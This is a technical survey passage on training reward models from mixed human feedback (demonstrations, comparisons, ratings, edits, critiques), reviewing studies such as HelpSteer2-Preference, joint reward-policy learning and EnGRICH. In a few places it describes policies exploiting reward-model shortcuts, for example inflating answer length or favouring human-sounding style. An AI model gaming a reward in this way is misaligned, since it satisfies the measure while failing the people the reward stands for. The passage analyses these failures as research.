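The smaller differences in the table mean little. The error margins on the sparse grid are consistent with ten runs that each succeeded or failed completely, in which case scores of 90 and 100 differ by only one run. Baur and colleagues also warn in the notes to their code that retraining a single run on a different computer can give a quite different result, though the averages should be similar.

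More importantly, this test corrupted feedback with noise, not a consistent bias, so the robustness to bad comparisons is little evidence of how the method would handle annotators who all like long answers.

### Changing the task after learning the reward

A reward that captures what people want should still work when the environment changes. To test this, Baur and colleagues froze their reward models, changed the environments and trained new policies. They made actions on two grids more random, altered the relative lengths of Acrobot's two links, and increased gravity and wind in LunarLander.

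When the environments changed, policies trained on the combined feedback lost less performance on the grids and in Acrobot than those trained on most single types. In LunarLander, demonstrations alone were better than the mixture both before and after the change. Behavioural cloning did badly in the changed environments, but a cloned policy can't retrain for new conditions, so this comparison mainly shows the benefit of having a reward at all.

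The grid test also does not cover the failure that Skalse and colleagues identified, which arises when outcome probabilities change. That failure affects only rewards that depend on an action's outcome, and MAVRL's grid rewards depended only on the current state.

Adding feedback types can't supply information that the original environment doesn't contain. Suppose every path a robot arm can take in one workshop passes a colleague at the same distance. Demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops from that workshop can't show how much distance matters, so the arm may crowd people in a roomier one. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment allows differences in behaviour that the first doesn't, some wrong reward can fit every possible piece of feedback from the first and still conflict with feedback from the second.

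The algorithm needed an average of 4 to 12 environments, depending on the task and feedback type, to cover every distinction available in its training set. A developer who wants a reward to transfer may therefore gain more from adding a second environment than from adding a second type of feedback.

### Simulated people who match the model

Nearly all the labels in the main experiment came from the same formulas that the learner used to interpret them. The experiment therefore tests whether MAVRL can combine evidence when its model of people is right. The corruption test changes the amount of noise but keeps most of these formulas, so it doesn't cover people who judge by regret, anchor on a draft or rate against their expectations.

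This matters most for stops. The simulated supervisor knew the optimal Q-value of every action, which no real supervisor does. The hazard model can add up mistakes over time, but the experiments set ρ to 0.1, so a mistake counted for only a tenth as much one step later. The simulated supervisor therefore reacted mainly to the latest bad action, like the simulated supervisors in *Q-OIL* whose results differed from real people's. The strong results for stops on two of the grids may not carry over to a person with an emergency button.

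The tasks were also small enough for two-layer networks, which trained in minutes on ordinary processors. Size alone may not be an obstacle, since *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies AVRIL to language models. It also notes that training the two networks together is difficult because the Q-values have to fit a reward that keeps changing. This part could be simpler for a chatbot whose whole answer is treated as one action. The noise parameters would be harder to set, because no simulator can supply the right β for an annotator who compares essays.

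## Mixed feedback in training language models

InstructGPT was trained on two types of human feedback, but its reward model used only one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes training the starting model on demonstrations and the reward model on people's rankings of the starting model's answers. The two types of feedback are combined only in the last stage, which trains the policy to score higher under the reward model and penalizes it for drifting from the starting model.

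Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, work out what this sequence produces when there is a fixed list of possible answers. The final policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability after training on demonstrations) × exp(R̂ / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two answers, λ is 1, and people favour answer A 80% of the time, both when they write answers and when they compare them. With 100 demonstrations and ten comparisons, the staged method multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 4 to 1 and gives A a probability of 94%. Pooling all 110 choices gives 80%. If chance makes six of the ten comparisons favour A instead of eight, the staged figure falls to 86% and the pooled figure only to 78%.

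A developer may well want the better answer more than 80% of the time, so the higher figure isn't a fault in itself. The weakness is that ten comparisons count as much as 100 demonstrations. Changing λ adjusts the balance, but for every prompt at once, including those with plenty of comparisons.

### Ratings and graded preferences for the same answers

Training one reward model on two types of human label is rarer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested it in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Annotators working for NVIDIA scored two answers to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could reject both answers but not declare a tie.

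Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, a far closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found between ratings and comparisons. Comparisons still added detail, because annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal.

Part of this agreement comes from the design. The same people gave their preferences immediately after their ratings, and the researchers kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair. They also dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely and the 22% whose average preference was close to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Because both labels come from the same people, the experiment tests whether a second type of label adds precision but provides little evidence on whether it corrects a bias.

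For the ratings, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict helpfulness, using squared error. For the comparisons, they tried three losses. Let Δ be the winner's score minus the loser's, let m be 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of the preference, and let F be the logistic function:

- ordinary Bradley-Terry: −log F(Δ)
- margin: −log F(Δ − m)
- scaled: −m log F(Δ)

The margin loss treats a strong preference as a large gap in reward, and stays high until the scores are well apart. The scaled loss treats it as more evidence, as if the same pair appeared three times in the data. Suppose annotators call one answer "much better" than another. If the reward model already scores it 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model scores it 3 points lower, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. The scaled loss therefore penalizes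 wrongly ranked pairs more heavily. It also gives the least weight to slight preferences, where annotators err most.

The researchers combined the two types of feedback by training on ratings first and then continuing with comparisons. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training data | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
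|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Ratings alone scored 93.0, and adding the second type of feedback improved on that only with the scaled loss. Extrapolating the change in the network's weights beyond the combined model raised the score to 94.1, after a search over 29 extrapolation factors.

Two controls help explain the gain. When the researchers replaced the comparisons in the second stage with ones inferred from the ratings, accuracy was 92.9, so the extra round of training wasn't enough by itself. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave 92.2. The researchers suggest that the comparison model's scores, which ranged from about −35 to 5, were a poor starting point for predicting ratings between 0 and 4.

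The gain of 0.7 points is small, since an accuracy of 93% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also picked each model's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score. Removing 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark lowered the combined model's score to 93.3, but they didn't retrain the ratings-only model without those prompts. Filtering the data had a larger effect than mixing feedback types, since keeping the disputed pairs and all the annotations cut the score from 93.7 to 92.3.

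Training in this order also loses the common scale across prompts that only the ratings could supply, because nothing in the second stage preserves it. The final model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the ratings model for filtering data by an absolute threshold and the combined model for reinforcement learning. Minimising both losses together might have kept the common scale, but they report no model trained that way.

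### From the combined reward model to a policy

Wang and colleagues then used the 94.1-point reward model to train the policy with two algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. PPO trains a second network to predict the average score, while their version of REINFORCE compared each answer with three others to the same prompt. They also trained policies directly on the preference comparisons with DPO.

| Policy | Arena-Hard win rate |
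|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 55.7% |
| DPO with the scaled loss | 52.9% |
| PPO with the combined reward model | 58.6% |
| REINFORCE with the combined reward model | 85.0% |

The last two policies used the same reward model but scored 26 points apart, so the choice of algorithm can outweigh a small improvement in reward model accuracy. The study doesn't isolate how mixing feedback types affects the policy. PPO with an older, ratings-only reward model reached 49.3%, but that reward model also started from an older Llama, and its policy had one round of training instead of two. A REINFORCE run with the new ratings-only reward model would have tested the effect more directly. The effect of the labels themselves is clearer for DPO, which reached 52.8% with direct comparisons and 47.7% with comparisons inferred from ratings.

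In October 2024 the combined reward model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench. By May 2025 the best models had passed 95%, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), and harder tests had replaced the benchmark. RewardBench's successor contains 1,865 cases, most of which pair one good answer with three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). The original ranking was also a doubtful guide to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) agrees with Razin and colleagues that accuracy isn't enough for good reinforcement learning, and advises developers to copy a successful reward model's recipe rather than the model itself.

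### One reward from demonstrations and comparisons

The joint method that Li and colleagues propose makes demonstrations train the reward model as well as the policy. It looks for the reward that maximises

w × log-likelihood of the demonstrations + log-likelihood of the comparisons

where w sets the balance. The comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model. The likelihood of a demonstration is the probability that the best policy for the candidate reward, with the usual drift penalty, would write that answer. The algorithm repeats three steps:

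1. It improves the policy against the current reward model.
2. It samples a demonstration and an answer from the policy, then raises the reward of the first and lowers that of the second.
3. It samples a comparison and raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's.

Once the policy's answers match the demonstrations, the two adjustments in step 2 cancel on average.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model with a billion parameters, and a separate public reward model scored its answers.

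| Training data | DPO | Staged RLHF | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

Halving the number of comparisons lowered the staged pipeline's score by 0.19 points and the joint method's by only 0.02, which is consistent with the demonstrations making up for the missing comparisons. At seven billion parameters, the model trained with the joint method averaged 64.8% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 63.2% for the one trained with DPO. The joint method's reward model scored 72.6% on RewardBench, compared with 71.2% for one trained on comparisons alone. All of that gain came from mathematics and coding, where accuracy rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on chat fell slightly.

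However, the "demonstrations" in the smaller experiment were 10,000 chatbot answers taken from Anthropic's comparison data, where annotators had preferred them. Both types of feedback therefore reflect the same kind of choice by the same pool of people, and probably share their biases. The result supports making fuller use of the preferred answers, but it doesn't show what happens when demonstrations written by experts are combined with crowdworkers' comparisons.

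### Learning where a text came from

In step 2, if people write the demonstrations and a model writes the other answers, the reward model can lower its loss by learning to tell human text from machine text. Stock phrases or formatting habits may distinguish the two more reliably than quality does. Adding comparisons may not fix this. When annotators compare two answers from the same model, their choices provide no evidence against rewarding human-sounding text, because both answers are machine-written.

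Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, show that machine-written demonstrations carry the same risk, since different models also have recognisable styles. They trained small language models on demonstrations from GPT-4. They then taught the reward model to separate a small model's answers from before this training from its answers afterwards, treating the later ones as good. Because both sets come from versions of one model, the reward model can rely less on style to tell them apart than if it compared GPT-4's answers with the small model's.

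This reward model picked better answers than the ones trained directly on GPT-4's text. In best-of-n selection for harmlessness, it beat a reward model trained on human comparisons in 42% of cases and lost in 23%. For helpfulness, it won 32% and lost 38%. GPT-4 judged the results and may have favoured a reward model derived from its own answers. The remedy also depends on the small model having learned something useful in the first round of training. If it mainly learned to imitate GPT-4's style, the reward model will reward that style.

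Another way to limit the problem is to restrict the reward model's inputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a reward model with only eight features of an answer, including its length and an AI judge's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The demonstrations, written by GPT-5.1, averaged 532 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When the reward model stayed fixed during training, the policy's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, demonstrations outscored the policy's answers only about 8% of the time.

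Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers kept their length near 648 tokens. The resulting policy beat the original model in 85.8% of decided cases, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained on the fixed reward. But removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a fixed reward and 84.6% for an updated one. Updating is therefore most valuable when a developer doesn't know in advance which shortcut the policy will learn.

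### Three ways to read an edit

People who use a writing assistant correct its drafts for their own purposes, so developers can collect edits without hiring anyone. A user might, for example, replace "Jacob Zuma" with "Cyril Ramaphosa" in a 400-word answer. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that each edit supports three kinds of training.

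- As a *target text*, the edited version is a demonstration, and the model learns to reproduce all 400 words.
- As a *preference*, the edited version wins a comparison against the draft.
- As a *cost*, the edit measures how bad the draft was. Two replaced words out of 400 give a cost of 0.005, and a model that predicts such costs can serve as a reward model with the sign reversed.

Of the ways to interpret a user's edits, treating their size as a penalty is the easiest to misuse, because size measures how much the user changed, not how much the change mattered. A draft that names the wrong president gets a penalty of 0.005, while one in an unwelcome tone might get 0.5.

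The other two readings rest on different assumptions about the editor. Misra and colleagues assume that an editor turns any draft into the ideal answer with probability at least γ. They prove that editing then reduces the distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones to at most 1 − γ times its original value. A model that imitates the edits can retain the remaining distance however much data it has, and with γ = 0.3 this could be 70% of the original.

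The preference reading has no such floor, because it uses only the direction of each edit. It does need drafts varied enough to cover the policies under consideration, and edits in each direction must be as common as the ideal policy implies. An editor who always adds words, whether or not they help, would therefore bias the result. Learning from cost works best when the cost follows a simple rule and the drafts already include good answers.

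To test the first two readings, the researchers simulated users with a language model. The simulated users had hidden preferences, such as bullet points for one kind of article and a question-and-answer style for another. Thorough users edited answers to fit all their preferences, while partial users edited for only some. After training, a thorough user edited 200 new answers. The table gives the average amount of editing relative to answer length, so lower is better.

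| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitating partial edits of summaries taught the model almost nothing, as the theory predicts. Training on the sum of the two losses cut the editing of summaries by more than half compared with either loss alone, without extra feedback. On emails with partial edits, though, training on the sum worked no better than leaving the model untrained. The researchers chose the weight between the losses by how well the model predicted held-out edits, which they suspect was a poor guide to how much users would edit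 later.

The method in the last row does not fix a weight in advance. It keeps all three trained policies and, as users edit, increasingly chooses the one whose answers need the fewest changes. It was never the best option, but its largest gap to the best was marginally smaller than that of the added losses. Some of DPO's poor scores may reflect unstable training, since its policies tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions. They didn't test the cost interpretation.

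### Comments and edits from 7,000 people

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which over 7,000 annotators from more than 80 countries wrote comments on 81,642 chatbot answers. Each comment opens with a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", followed by reasons. Other annotators then edited 14,461 of the answers to follow the comments. The researchers left out answers that most people had rated perfectly helpful or not helpful, so the edits cover only the middle of the range.

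One model was trained to write comments and another to carry out edits. After training on human edits as target texts, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. People keep most of the words when they edit, so copying the draft reproduces most of the target.

A second type of feedback stopped the copying. For 3,274 answers, the researchers had a good edit and a bad one that ignored the comments. They trained a reward model to prefer the good edit to both the bad edit and no edit, then used it for reinforcement learning. The comparisons thus corrected a fault in the demonstrations. The effect on overall quality was less clear, because the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 86.4% to 87.0%, which is within the margin of error of about 1.5 points.

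The new comparisons may have introduced another bias. Bad edits shortened the draft by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened it by 33, so the reward model could have learned to favour longer edits. After reinforcement learning, answers on one benchmark grew from 2,284 to 2,614 characters. Wang and colleagues attribute this growth to the model no longer copying, which probably explains part of the increase.

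The whole system scored 92.7% on Arena-Hard when scaled up to eight drafts and 16 useful comments on each, compared with 85.0% for the underlying model. When people compared the two on 44 prompts, they preferred the system's answer on 16 and the underlying model's on seven, and called the rest about equal. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

### Critiques and rubrics

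A written critique can explain what is wrong with an answer, which a rating or comparison can't, but it is difficult to turn into a training signal. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) turned critiques into demonstrations. It had a model revise its answer several times, then trained on the revision that best followed the critique. This method requires a capable model. When the task was to remove offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time with 175 billion parameters and 8.7% of the time with about 7 billion.

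*HelpSteer2-Preference* trained a reward model to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing the better answer. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%. With fewer than 7,000 training pairs and reasons written in no fixed format, imitating the explanations seems to have been a distraction. In *HelpSteer3*, comments raised the editing model's score from 84.5% to 86.4% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, but lowered it from 67.4% to 64.4% on the easier prompts of AlpacaEval.

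*Generative reward models* write a critique and then a verdict, and developers usually reward them for the right verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnGRICH* that this training often reinforces worthless critiques, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Newer methods also grade the model's critiques against human ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards both a correct verdict and similarity to a human critique, and trains a second model to estimate that similarity for comparisons that have no human critique.

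*EnGRICH* uses a *rubric*, a list of points that a good critique of the two answers should cover. An AI teacher extracts the points from 12,000 human critiques, and one model learns to write such lists itself. Another checks whether the reward model's critique covers each point correctly, misses it or gets it wrong. With m correct, u missing and e wrong, the critique's grade is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

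A critique that gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The grade counts only if the verdict is right, so that a persuasive critique can't earn credit for the wrong choice.

Another 48,000 comparisons come without critiques. For these, the model that writes rubrics gets a higher reward when its rubric grades critiques with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. The model thus learns what to look for from a few critiques, and the many comparisons are used to test whether those criteria predict people's choices.

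Li and colleagues report improvements over training on verdicts alone and over earlier ways of using critiques, on seven benchmarks and with two language models. Part of the benefit could come from the AI teacher, which interprets every human critique before the reward model learns from it.

### Human labels and AI labels

Many of these results depend on AI systems that stand in for people, either as a source of feedback or as a judge.

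| Study | Source of the feedback | Main judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons, Wang and colleagues | People | RewardBench for the reward model, GPT-4 for the policy |
| Comments and edits, Wang and colleagues | People | GPT-4, with a small human test |
| Joint learning, Li and colleagues | People's choices in the small experiment, AI text and labels in the larger one | Another reward model and automatic tests |
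| Demonstrations, Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and public reward models |
| Eight features, Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek | Gemini |
| Edits, Misra and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users |
| Critiques, Li and colleagues | People's critiques by way of an AI teacher, plus public comparison data | Seven benchmarks |

The source of the labels can strongly affect how well a reward model appears to perform. For the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, people labelled the correct answers in some sets and GPT-4 labelled them in others. The combined model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* came within 2.2 points of its closest rival, Skywork, on the sets labelled by people, but fell 11 to 19 points behind on those labelled by GPT-4. The researchers suggest that Skywork had learned GPT-4's preferences, because its training data included GPT-4's judgements. Even the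 smaller of the gaps on the GPT-4 sets is more than ten times the 0.7 points gained by adding the second type of human label.
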